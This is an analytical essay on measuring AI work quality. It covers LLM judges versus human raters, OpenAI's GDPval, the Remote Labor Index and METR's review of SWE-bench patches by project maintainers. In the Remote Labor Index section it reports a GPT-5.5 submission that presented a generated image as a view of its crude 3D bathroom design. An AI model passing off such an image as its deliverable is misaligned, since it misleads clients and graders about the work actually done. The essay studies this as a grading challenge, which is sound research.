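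A judge that works well on one kind of material may also do badly on another. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on general chatbot answers but 20th on questions with objectively correct answers. The MIT tasks include both kinds of work, such as training plans and restaurant bills.

Updating the model used as a judge is a particular problem for studies that track AI progress over several years. Sunkavalli found that replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the scores of the same essays by an average of 133 points out of 1,000. A shift of the same relative size on the MIT scale would be about one point. If every worker had scored one point lower, the acceptance share would have been about 50% instead of 60%, a drop equal to at least a year of progress at the survey's rate. A researcher who updated the judge halfway through such a study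 could easily conclude that AI had stopped improving.

Keeping the old version isn't always possible, because providers can withdraw access to a model, as one did during Sunkavalli's study. An overlap sample, like the one Ledingham and colleagues used for exposure labels, need not be large. Twenty essays scored by both versions were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes Sunkavalli examined, but the smallest change took about 100 essays to detect.

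### When the judge and the worker disagree

The MIT data include only one worker's rating for each answer, so they can't be used to determine which rating is right when a worker gives an 8 and Claude Opus gives a 4. Lyu and Thompson therefore treat the workers' ratings as the target for the judges to reproduce, without claiming that those ratings are correct.

The strictest language-model judges might be grading more accurately than the workers. Workers can miss mistakes in polished text, and a model might check a hotel rota more thoroughly than a paid participant. If workers as a group grade too generously, any accurate judge will look strict. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader point that agreement with human ratings supports a judge only if those ratings are valid, which researchers often assume without checking.

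The judges can't all be right, since they accept anything from 3% to 98% of the same answers. Most of them are far from the true share, whatever it is.

Essay marking offers a better test, because one of Sunkavalli's collections has scores from two trained people for every essay. The two people's average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale. All 11 models that marked these essays gave lower scores than the people did in every set, by an average of 12% to 31% of the scale. This suggests that strict marking is common among current models, but it is weaker evidence about the MIT survey, whose workers had no training as raters and no agreed examples of a 7.

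There is also some evidence that the workers didn't answer at random. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku completed the whole survey, and their responses correlated with the workers' at 0.46 to 0.73 on questions such as how long a task takes and how often it comes up, but always below 0.17 on the quality of the AI answers. Careless clicking by the workers would have lowered both sets of correlations. The comparison is rough, because tasks differ greatly in length, while five AI answers to the same assignment may be quite similar.

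Second ratings and answers with known mistakes would help to show whether the workers or the language-model judges rate more accurately. Without them, a judge's acceptance share is no more trustworthy than the workers', and using most of the judges would have produced a very different share.

### What to report

Lyu and Thompson end with a reporting standard for studies that average the scores of LLM judges. It has six parts:

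1. Decide what the scores will be used to estimate, such as an acceptance share or an occupational average, before choosing the judge.
2. Report how often the judge orders pairs correctly, both with and without ties, and how many pairs it puts in any order. If it sees several answers together, vary their order.
3. Report the mean bias, the spread of the scores, their full distribution and the acceptance share at several cut-offs.
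4. Compare the judge with simple programs, such as one that counts words or one that predicts the average for each occupation.
5. Give margins of error that suit the level of the results, and report how reliable the human ratings are at that level.
6. Confirm the chosen judge on data that played no part in choosing it.

The comparison with simple programs is probably the most useful addition to normal practice, because it takes little effort and changes how several of the results should be read. A pair accuracy of 63% is less impressive when a word counter gets 64%, and agreement with workers on 69% of occupations is less impressive when a program that accepts everything does equally well.

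The study doesn't fully meet its own standard. The judges that were given several answers together always received them in the same order, and that order was related to which model had written each answer. Lyu and Thompson had also looked at the test results many times before writing them up, so they describe all the test analyses as exploratory. But when they ran eight of the configurations on the validation ratings, each configuration's bias was within about 0.1 points of its value on the test ratings, so the judges' strictness is unlikely to be due to chance in the test sample.

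Yang and colleagues would add a record of how the software handled the judge's output, including verdicts it couldn't read. In one of their own experiments, the program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, and they kept no log of how often this happened. Lyu and Thompson ran into a similar fault when some software silently ignored their instruction to turn off a model's reasoning mode. As a result, in one run, only 22.7% of the answers that the judge saw in sets received readable scores, and the scores for answers it saw one at a time shifted without an error message.

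Arawjo recommends that researchers publish the judge's exact version and prompt, choose the answers for human rating at random, and collect at least 30 human ratings for each group they compare. They should tune the judge's prompt only on separate data, because a prompt tuned on the same answers will seem more accurate than it is.

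## GDPval: professionals comparing AI work with human work

In *GDPval*, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark, graders compare a professional's finished work with the AI's and say which is better, whereas workers in the MIT survey had to imagine what an average colleague would have written. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI has released 220 of them, five for each occupation, and its published results come from these released tasks.

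GDPval's tasks are much closer to office work than a 150-word assignment with a 700-word answer. Both the inputs and the outputs can be files. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a document of written steps and a document of screenshots into a formatted PDF guide to booking accommodation for new members. Other tasks involve spreadsheets, slides, engineering drawings, audio or video. About two thirds of the tasks come with at least one reference file, and the median task in the open set takes a professional five hours.

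The requests are still unusually clear. When OpenAI's researchers cut them to 42% of their length on average, leaving out hints such as where to find a figure in the files, GPT-5 did worse.

### How OpenAI chose the occupations

The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector they took the four or five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay.

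GDPval used GPT-4o to label each O\*NET task, given its occupation and sector, as 0 for "primarily manual/physical" or 1 for "primarily digital/knowledge work". GDPval then weighted the tasks by O\*NET's ratings of relevance, importance and frequency. An occupation counted as digital if the tasks labelled 1 carried at least 60% of the weight.

Neither label, digital or manual, clearly fits talking to someone face to face. For counter and rental clerks, GPT-4o labelled advising customers on the care of merchandise as digital, but greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as manual. The same method classes 81% of registered nurses' work as digital, which seems high.

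The rental clerks qualified with a digital share of 63.9%. Each of their ten digital tasks carries between 5.7% and 7.0% of the weight, so relabelling any one of them as non-digital would have removed the occupation from the benchmark. Most of the other occupations cleared the threshold by a wider margin, and 34 of the 44 have a digital share of at least 80%.

To check the labels, the researchers compared each occupation's digital share with scores from a 2011 framework by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, which measures how analytical, interpersonal, routine or physical a job is. Occupations with a higher digital share scored higher for non-routine cognitive work and lower for manual work. This is decent evidence that GPT-4o can distinguish clearly digital occupations, such as accounting, from clearly manual ones, such as roofing, but weak evidence about borderline cases. The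 check is also limited because both measures draw on O\*NET data. The paper doesn't describe any comparison with labels from people.

Labelling errors matter less here than in the MIT survey, because GPT-4o's labels determined which occupations entered the benchmark but not which tasks. Professionals wrote the tasks from their own work. OpenAI's models flagged submissions that looked too simple or didn't mainly involve a computer, but the professionals could overrule these flags. A wrong label might therefore add an occupation such as rental clerk, but it wouldn't remove the hardest accounting tasks.

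The tasks still come only from the digital part of each job. The researchers excluded physical work and work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. The five nursing tasks therefore provide evidence only about nurses' paperwork. The open set covers 208 of 1,470 O\*NET tasks, or 14%.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O\*NET. They argue that anyone tracking the best models should test the fields where those models will have the most impact, so their benchmark covers areas such as chip design and leaves out government and real estate. This approach makes sense for comparing expensive models. But it selects fields where AI looks promising, so using it to estimate how much paid work AI can do would introduce the bias that O\*NET helps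 researchers avoid.

### The graders and the blind comparison

Graders needed at least four years of full-time experience in the occupation, compared with six months in the MIT survey. The professionals who took part had 14 years of experience on average. OpenAI checked applicants' CVs, interviewed them with the help of AI, gave graders a questionnaire about their occupation and accepted about one applicant in ten. It paid at least $40 an hour.

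A grader reads the request and the reference files, compares the unlabelled pieces of work and explains the verdict in writing. The AI's work can be rated better than, as good as or worse than the professional's. A comparison takes over an hour on average, which gives graders reasonable time to open the files and check the figures.

Each model did every task in the open set three times, and three people graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Because these comparisons cover only 220 tasks, the margin of error for a win rate near 50% is between two and seven percentage points, depending on how similar the nine verdicts on each task are.

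The comparison is not perfectly blind. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but left the content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader who recognised the AI's work could have rated it higher or lower for that reason.

### What 71% and 66% agreement mean

OpenAI also built an **automated grader**, an LLM judge based on GPT-5. It compares the same pairs of outputs using a scoring guide that experts wrote. The paper reports 71% agreement between two human graders and 66% between a human and the automated grader, and describes the second figure as "only 5% below" the first.

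To calculate agreement, the researchers turn each verdict into a number: 1 if the grader prefers the AI's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the professional's. For two verdicts on the same output,

agreement = 1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

Two identical verdicts score 1, opposite preferences score 0, and a tie paired with a preference scores 0.5. If one grader rates an output better than the human work, another rates it as good and a third rates it worse, the three pairs of verdicts score 0.5, 0.5 and 0, an average of 33%. Averaged over all the outputs, agreement is 70.8% between pairs of humans and 65.7% between a human and the automated grader.

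Much of this agreement would occur by chance. If two graders gave random verdicts, with wins, ties and losses for the AI in proportions w, t and l, their expected agreement would be

chance agreement = 1 − 2wl − t(1 − t)

Chance agreement is 52% for a model with 40% wins, 20% ties and 40% losses. It is much higher for a weak model, because nearly every verdict is a loss. The paper gives win rates of 12.5% for GPT-4o and 39.0% for GPT-5. If all their other results were losses, chance agreement would be 78% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-5.

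*GDPval* gives no chance-corrected figure, on the grounds that statistics such as Cohen's kappa are "less directly applicable" to ordinal verdicts. This is a poor reason, because weighted kappa handles ordinal scales and its simplest version measures observed agreement with the same formula as above.

Chance agreement averages about 59% across five of the tested models, again ignoring ties. The table shows approximate kappas, which correct for chance agreement, using both this figure and 52%. They assume that the automated grader gives wins and losses in the same proportions as people do.

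| Chance agreement | Two humans | Human and automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 59% | 0.29 | 0.16 |

A gap of five points on a scale from 0 to 100 is between a quarter and nearly half of the margin by which human agreement exceeds chance.

Agreement with one person also understates how much accuracy graders lose when the automated grader replaces experts. Suppose that one piece of work in every pair is truly better, that there are no ties and that graders make mistakes independently. Experts who are right 82% of the time would then agree with one another on about 71% of pairs. To agree with them on 66%, the automated grader would have to be right about 74% of the time. A majority of three experts would be right about 92% of the time. Three runs of the automated grader might be hardly better than one, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

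The researchers also left 12 of the 220 tasks out of the agreement figures because the automated grader often couldn't grade them or was unlikely to do so reliably. Some require the internet or a programming language other than Python, and the grader handles sounds other than speech poorly. OpenAI recommends using human experts as graders and does not consider the automated grader a full substitute.

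### Strong models and OpenAI's own models

Both kinds of agreement are highest for weak models. The researchers explain that weak models' work is easier to tell apart from a professional's and less likely to win. The first reason makes the graders' decision easier, but the second partly reflects the higher agreement expected by chance when one side usually wins. As models approach professional quality, graders disagree more, so single verdicts become less reliable at the stage when people most want to know whether AI has caught up.

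Another problem with the automated grader is that it agrees with people less often when it grades OpenAI's more capable models than when it grades other companies' models. Its agreement with people is closest to the agreement between people when it grades other companies' models. The researchers link this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers.

Favouritism is a plausible explanation, since the grader is a version of GPT-5, but lower agreement alone doesn't prove it. A grader that scored OpenAI's models too low would also disagree with people more often. A direct test would compare the win rates that people and the automated grader give each model. If the automated grader gave higher win rates than people did only to OpenAI's models, favouritism would be the likely cause. This bias would be especially harmful in a ranking because it would shift only one company's scores.

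### Counting ties

The best-known result is that Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, produced work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The first version of the paper described this figure as "just over half", which the researchers later corrected to "just under half".

The same verdicts can make AI look worse than professionals, better than them or equal to them, depending on how ties are counted. Suppose graders prefer the AI's work in 40 comparisons out of 100, prefer the professional's in 40 and call 20 ties. The AI's score is 40% if only wins count, 60% if ties count as successes and 50% if each tie counts as half.

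OpenAI's 2026 *GDPval* poster compares models with a "50% parity line". This line is too low for a score that includes ties, because an AI that wins as often as it loses will score above 50% if there are any ties. In the example above, it scores 60%.

Claude Opus 4.1 was behind the professionals however common ties were, because graders preferred the professional's work in 52.4% of comparisons. The top model on the 2026 poster won or tied about 74% of the time and lost about 26%, so it was ahead of the professionals unless ties made up 48% or more of the results, which seems unlikely.

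Anyone quoting a *GDPval* score should specify whether it counts wins alone or wins plus ties. According to Epoch AI, the public leaderboard gives both, and Epoch's own chart shows wins alone by default. Aman Arora's December 2025 review of *GDPval* refers to a 70.9% "win rate" against professionals, which could mean either.

### Layout and plain text

Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. Claude had the highest win rate for every type of output except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Win rates for plain text were low overall.

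One explanation is that graders favour attractive layout, so models do worse when the output is plain text. Another is that the tasks themselves differ. *GDPval* cautions that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work. If many of them require a delicate reply to a customer, for example, AI might lose because people write such replies better, and changing the file format wouldn't help.

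The published win rates aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and with only five open tasks per occupation, there are few chances to compare formats within the same job. Researchers could convert the AI's and the professional's documents to plain text and ask new graders to compare them. If the AI's win rate fell, that would mean its layout had been helping.

Poor layout can also lower a model's win rate. Stray black squares appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs until the researchers gave it a longer prompt, with instructions to convert its files to images and inspect them. The squares then disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with severe formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. Better layout may not account for the whole gain, because the prompt also included instructions to check the content, and the researchers improved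 the setup in other ways, including having GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts.

Graders can have good reason to prefer a well-laid-out document. The golf club's guide was meant to be easy to follow and "professionally branded", and a real manager would send back an ugly one. But polish may also hide mistakes. When the researchers sorted graders' written reasons, they found factual errors reported in only 2% to 3% of each model's outputs, but graders can mention only the errors they notice.

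### One professional's work as the standard

A human example spares graders the guesswork of absolute ratings and may also expose weaknesses that are hard to see in an AI's answer alone. For example, an AI's budget might look complete until a grader notices that the professional's includes another department. In *GDPval*, win rates are highest for tasks of up to two hours and decline steadily as tasks get longer, whereas acceptance in the MIT survey falls only slightly. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, but one possible reason is that an MIT worker who reads a neat 700-word answer to a week-long assignment does not see what a person could have produced in that week.

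The drawback is that the result depends on how good the professional's work is. Suppose the quality of both the AI's work and the professionals' work varies from task to task with a standard deviation of one point, and their averages are equal. The AI then wins half the time. The same AI outputs would win about 36% of the time against professionals whose average is half a point higher, and about 64% of the time against professionals whose average is half a point lower.

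OpenAI's professionals were probably better than average, given their experience and the selection process. They also had an advantage over the models because the same person wrote the request and did the work, and so knew what was wanted even where the request was vague. Someone working for a benchmark may take less care than someone whose job depends on the result, but several rounds of review should have caught most careless work.

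A second professional could do each task from the same request, and graders could compare the two human versions. If the second professional won or tied only 45% of the time, Claude's 47.6% would look very good. GDPval values a professional's time at $361 per task in the open set, so a second set of human work would cost about $80,000 before grading. It would probably cost more, because experts this experienced charge above the median wage.

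A win rate also doesn't measure how much of the AI's work is usable. OpenAI's researchers asked other experts to review the GPT-5 outputs that had lost. These experts rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic, and thought 23% were better than the professional's work. The remaining 48% or so were acceptable but weaker.

GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so at most about 18% of its outputs were losses that these experts considered unfit for use. If all its wins and ties were usable, more than 80% of its work was usable, although its win rate was 39%. Usability is a looser standard than the MIT survey's cut-off of 7, since an "acceptable" output might still need edits.

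The estimated time savings depend heavily on the standard for accepting the AI's work. GDPval assumes that a professional spends 109 minutes reviewing the AI's work, then spends 404 minutes redoing the task whenever the AI doesn't win. Trying GPT-5 once then makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast. If the professional redid only the 18% of tasks with unfit outputs, they would be about 2.2 times as fast.

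### The latest scores

OpenAI's newest published GDPval figure is roughly 74%, from its 2026 poster. The poster describes expert grading as the benchmark's method but doesn't specify who graded the updated results.

Most newer scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It runs the 220 open tasks and uses LLM judges instead of people. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1000 on its rating scale, and systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* lists the scores from that month. A newer scale instead fixes the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score on this scale in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*.

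| Model | Score | Compared with | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 47.6%, ties included | Professionals | People |
| Top model on OpenAI's poster (2026) | About 74%, ties included | Professionals | Not specified |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 1818 | Human work at about 1000 | AI models |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (late 2026) | 1866 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 | AI models |

The ratings use the Elo system, which chess players use to rank themselves. On the usual Elo scale, the expected score of model A against model B, with a tie as half a win, is

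1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

A rating of 1818 against 1000 therefore implies that Claude Fable 5 would beat human work about 99% of the time. Part of the jump from 74% must come from better models. But the LLM judges may also favour AI-written work more than experts do, and measuring how much would require a panel of human graders.

The newer scale doesn't support comparisons with people. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each judge compares one AI model's work with another's. The company picks GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5 to judge each comparison. It hides which model produced each piece of work and randomizes their order.

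The ranking does not clearly show that judges favour their makers' models. Anthropic, which made the judge Claude Opus 5, has nine of the top 15 places, but OpenAI, which also made a judge, has none, and the models in second and third place come from Meta and Kimi, which made no judges. The top three scores, 1866, 1857 and 1856, have margins of error of about 26 points, so their order could easily be due to chance.

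A model can score highly on these tasks and still do poorly on less tidy work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 1830 on Artificial Analysis' newer scale.

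## Freelance projects and code changes: would the client or maintainer accept the work?

Workers in the MIT survey guessed what a manager would think of an answer, and GDPval's graders chose the better of two pieces of work without having to decide whether either was good enough to use. Two other evaluations come closer to a real decision to accept work. For the Remote Labor Index (RLI), evaluators judge whether a client would accept an AI's version of a freelance project. In a study by METR, maintainers of widely used software judge whether they would add an AI's code to it.

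### Projects from the freelance market

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents projects that professionals had already completed. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for short jobs. On average, these freelancers had worked 2,341 hours and earned about $23,000 through the site. The researchers paid them an average of $41 per project for 550 past projects, added some work from elsewhere, and removed unsuitable projects over several rounds of review, which left 240.

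Each project consists of a brief, any input files and the professional's finished work. One brief is for two Halloween advertisements using a client's recipe photos. Another is for a bathroom redesign and six furniture layouts for the rest of the flat. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

People, not a language model, decided which kinds of work to include. They left out work that is physical, needs a team or involves talking to the client. They also excluded files that their viewing software couldn't display and work that nobody can judge on the spot, such as improving a website's search ranking.

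Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing for a different reason. AI could already do many such projects, so including them would reveal little. The MIT team's screen instead kept the tasks where AI looked useful. Leaving out easy work makes sense in a benchmark for tracking progress, but it makes the success rate too low as an estimate for all freelance work. If the excluded writing made up a tenth of the market and AI could do 60% of it, including it would raise a success rate of 2.5% to about 8%.

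### Three votes on each project

An evaluator reads the brief, looks through the professional's work and the AI's, and chooses one of three ratings:

1. The AI's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is much worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the professional's work.

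Three people rate each project independently, and the majority decides. The **automation rate** is the percentage of projects rated 2 or 3.

The scale combines two questions, whether the work is as good as the professional's and whether a client would accept it, and the answers can differ. A logo might be clearly plainer than the professional's but still good enough for a small café, so neither a 1 nor a 2 quite fits. Such cases could be common. When OpenAI had experts re-examine GPT-5's losing work in GDPval, they found about half of it acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

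The evaluators were trained workers and subject experts, and spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison. GDPval's graders took over an hour, though its tasks were typically half as long. The RLI evaluators could often work quickly because they were told to stop at the first fatal flaw, and many flaws were obvious, such as a video lasting eight seconds instead of eight minutes. About 18% of the AI's submissions had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete.

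Unlike GDPval's graders, these evaluators knew which work was the professional's, and their training covered common faults in AI work. This probably helped them find real faults, but it may also have made them harsher.

Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every AI success. Two of them also regraded 50 random comparisons to look for work that the evaluators had wrongly rejected, and found none. Finding none in 50 is compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the 2.5% success rate of the best agent, Manus. Manus might therefore have done acceptable work on about 8% of the projects, which is still very low.

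### Agreement when nearly everything fails

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether the AI had succeeded, but even careless evaluators would agree on most of these projects, because anyone can see that a corrupted file is useless.

The paper doesn't report how often individual evaluators accepted the AI's work. If each evaluator accepted 4% of it, they would agree 92.3% of the time by chance, and 94.4% agreement would give a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.27. The table shows what would happen if kappa stayed the same while the AI improved.

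| Share that each evaluator accepts | Agreement by chance | Agreement with a kappa of 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 92% | 94% |
| 16% | 73% | 80% |
| 41% | 52% | 65% |

Kappa could rise if many of the new successes were as obvious as the old failures, or fall if most of the work were borderline.

The best hint comes from a second set of ratings, in which evaluators compared two AI versions of a project and could choose either one or call them equal. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. They rarely preferred opposite versions but often disagreed about whether one was better, so close calls are evidently much harder to judge than whether a file is corrupted.

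Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the automation rate to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and allowing more time per project. Measuring agreement again for each generation of models would show whether these changes are needed. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard, lists models released in 2026 but still gives the original agreement figure of 94.4%.

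### From 2.5% to 41.3%

By July 2026, the best score had risen to 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Human evaluators at Scale Labs graded the work. The first published figure, 16.1%, covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. The rate would have been 14.6% if the model had failed the other 22, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report.

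The models also worked under better conditions than when the benchmark launched. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Each model had up to 24 hours and could use more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised its drafts. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects improvements in both the models and the set-up. These conditions are reasonable for estimating what AI can do, since even $150 is less than the median price of a project.

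Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The model scored 41.3%, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%). These scores come from Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, which doesn't identify the graders and refers readers to the system card for its methods.

Who graded the work matters a great deal on this benchmark. The Center for AI Safety built an LLM judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would, then calibrated it so that its acceptance rate for four older models matched the human one. On two newer models, the judge was far too generous:

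| Model | Human evaluators | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, used for calibration | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but the calibration failed on newer models. That error would have made progress look much faster than it was.

Nothing on Anthropic's page suggests that it used such a judge. If it did, and the judge was too generous by the same 10 to 12 points, human graders would have given a score of about 30%. If the judge instead multiplied the true rate by the same factor, they would have given between 14% and 18%. All of these estimates are several times the launch score, but they would lead to quite different forecasts. If people graded the work, the remaining uncertainty is how well they agreed. Rechecking every success would also take much longer than at launch, because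 41.3% of 240 projects is about 99 successes, compared with six for Manus.

One GPT-5.5 submission shows why this work is hard to grade. The model's 3D design of a bathroom was crude, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture and presented that as a view of the design. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, but an LLM judge may not be able to operate the software, and a person in a hurry may not open the file.

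The newer RLI results resemble the MIT survey's flat relationship between success and task duration. AI agents succeed no less often on projects that take people longer, and if anything slightly more often. The RLI agents had to deliver finished files, so the MIT survey's 700-word limit can't be the only reason for a flat curve. The mix of work may be another. According to the Center for AI Safety, transcribing music is quick for a professional but beyond current AI, while some digital art takes a person hours and AI only minutes. In a benchmark that includes both, length is a poor guide to difficulty for AI, even if longer projects are harder within each trade.

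### Code that passes its tests

METR studied acceptance in software, where the person who decides is easier to identify. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI writes a patch (a change to the code), and automated tests check whether it fixes the problem. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the official version.

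For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the problems. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable.

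On average, the AI's success rate was 34.9 percentage points lower when measured by maintainers' decisions than by the tests. The published figures imply that maintainers accepted about two in five of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed a real fault. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. An employer might treat the two kinds differently, since an experienced programmer can often tidy working code quickly. On the MIT scale, a patch that only needs tidying might get a 6 and count as a failure.

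Most of the patches were small. The human versions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR review. In that review, METR's own staff judged one model's work on 18 tasks. The newer study is better designed because it used real maintainers, tested more models, and hid who wrote each patch, but it provides little evidence about large pieces of software. It also gave each model only one attempt and no chance to respond to the maintainer's comments, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do.

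### Human code under the same review

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had already merged all of them. This is partly because people disagree about code, and since every patch had already been accepted once, a second review could only lower the acceptance rate. Standards may also have changed since the original decisions, and the maintainers had to work without their usual automatic checks. But some may have recognised an old patch, which would have made the rate too high.

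METR uses the human result to adjust the AI results:

adjusted rate = share of AI patches accepted / share of human patches accepted

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted acceptance rate is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. This adjustment reduces the average gap between test pass rates and maintainer acceptance rates from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2.

The adjustment assumes that the 32% of human patches that maintainers rejected were good, that maintainers reject good AI patches equally often, and that they never accept a bad patch. If they accepted one bad patch in ten, the MIT analysis's formula for correcting wrong verdicts would change the 34% to 41% instead of 50%, and the gap would be wider than METR reports.

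The human rate also comes from only 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR leaves out of its error bars. On a rough calculation, this alone could put the adjusted gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. The gap is therefore hard to dismiss, though its exact size is doubtful.

The results are similar under a looser standard, which counts a patch as successful if the maintainer considers it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches then succeed, and the unadjusted gap for AI patches is 23.8 points. The evidence that the gap grew over time is weaker. METR estimates that the adjusted success rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly when maintainers judged the patches than when tests did. If only the best model of each period is included, the difference is 4.1 points and could easily be due to chance.

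### Stated acceptance and real decisions

None of these raters made a real decision about whether to accept the work. RLI evaluators imagined a client, much as MIT workers imagined a manager, although the RLI evaluators could see work of a standard that a client would accept. METR's maintainers came closest to a real decision, because they decide whether to accept code in their own projects and have to deal with any bad code they let in, but they knew that nobody would merge these patches.

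A real decision to accept work also depends on its price. The RLI agents' work cost an average of $2.34 to generate at launch. A café owner who would reject a clumsy logo from a designer charging $200 might happily use the same logo for $2. Someone else might reject good work because checking it takes too long, or because they don't want to be responsible for it. Raters who are asked whether a reasonable client or manager would accept the work have to guess how much these things matter.

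METR's results still suggest two reasons for caution when an MIT worker says a manager would accept an answer. The first is that people often reject work for reasons specific to their workplace. A patch can fix the problem but ignore the project's conventions. The restaurants and offices that GPT-5 invented have few conventions to break, so MIT workers had fewer reasons to reject an answer than a real manager would.

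Even good human work doesn't always pass, so the MIT survey's 60% needs a human baseline. METR's 68% can't serve as that baseline because it comes from programmers reviewing code.

Comparing success rates across studies doesn't measure how generous the workers in the MIT survey were. GPT-5's work was at least as good as the professional's on 1.7% of RLI projects but in about 39% of GDPval comparisons. Both figures are for the same model, but the tasks, tools and standard of success differ, and nobody has separated their effects. Comparing the survey's 60% with Fable 5.2's 41.3% is even less informative, because the newest models in the survey are from August 2025.

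METR's comparison is cleaner, since the tests and the maintainers judged the same patches. But it measures the gap between tests and maintainers, not the gap between workers and managers that matters for the MIT figure. An experienced worker may already mark an answer down for faults that a test would miss, so subtracting METR's 24 points from the MIT figure would make no sense.

Researchers could directly measure the gap between workers' ratings and managers' decisions by offering AI-written work to managers who need it, at a real price, and recording whether they use it. Workers from the same occupation would rate the same work beforehand on the MIT scale. If managers used most of the work rated 7, the survey's cut-off would be about right, and if they used only work rated 9, it would be too low.
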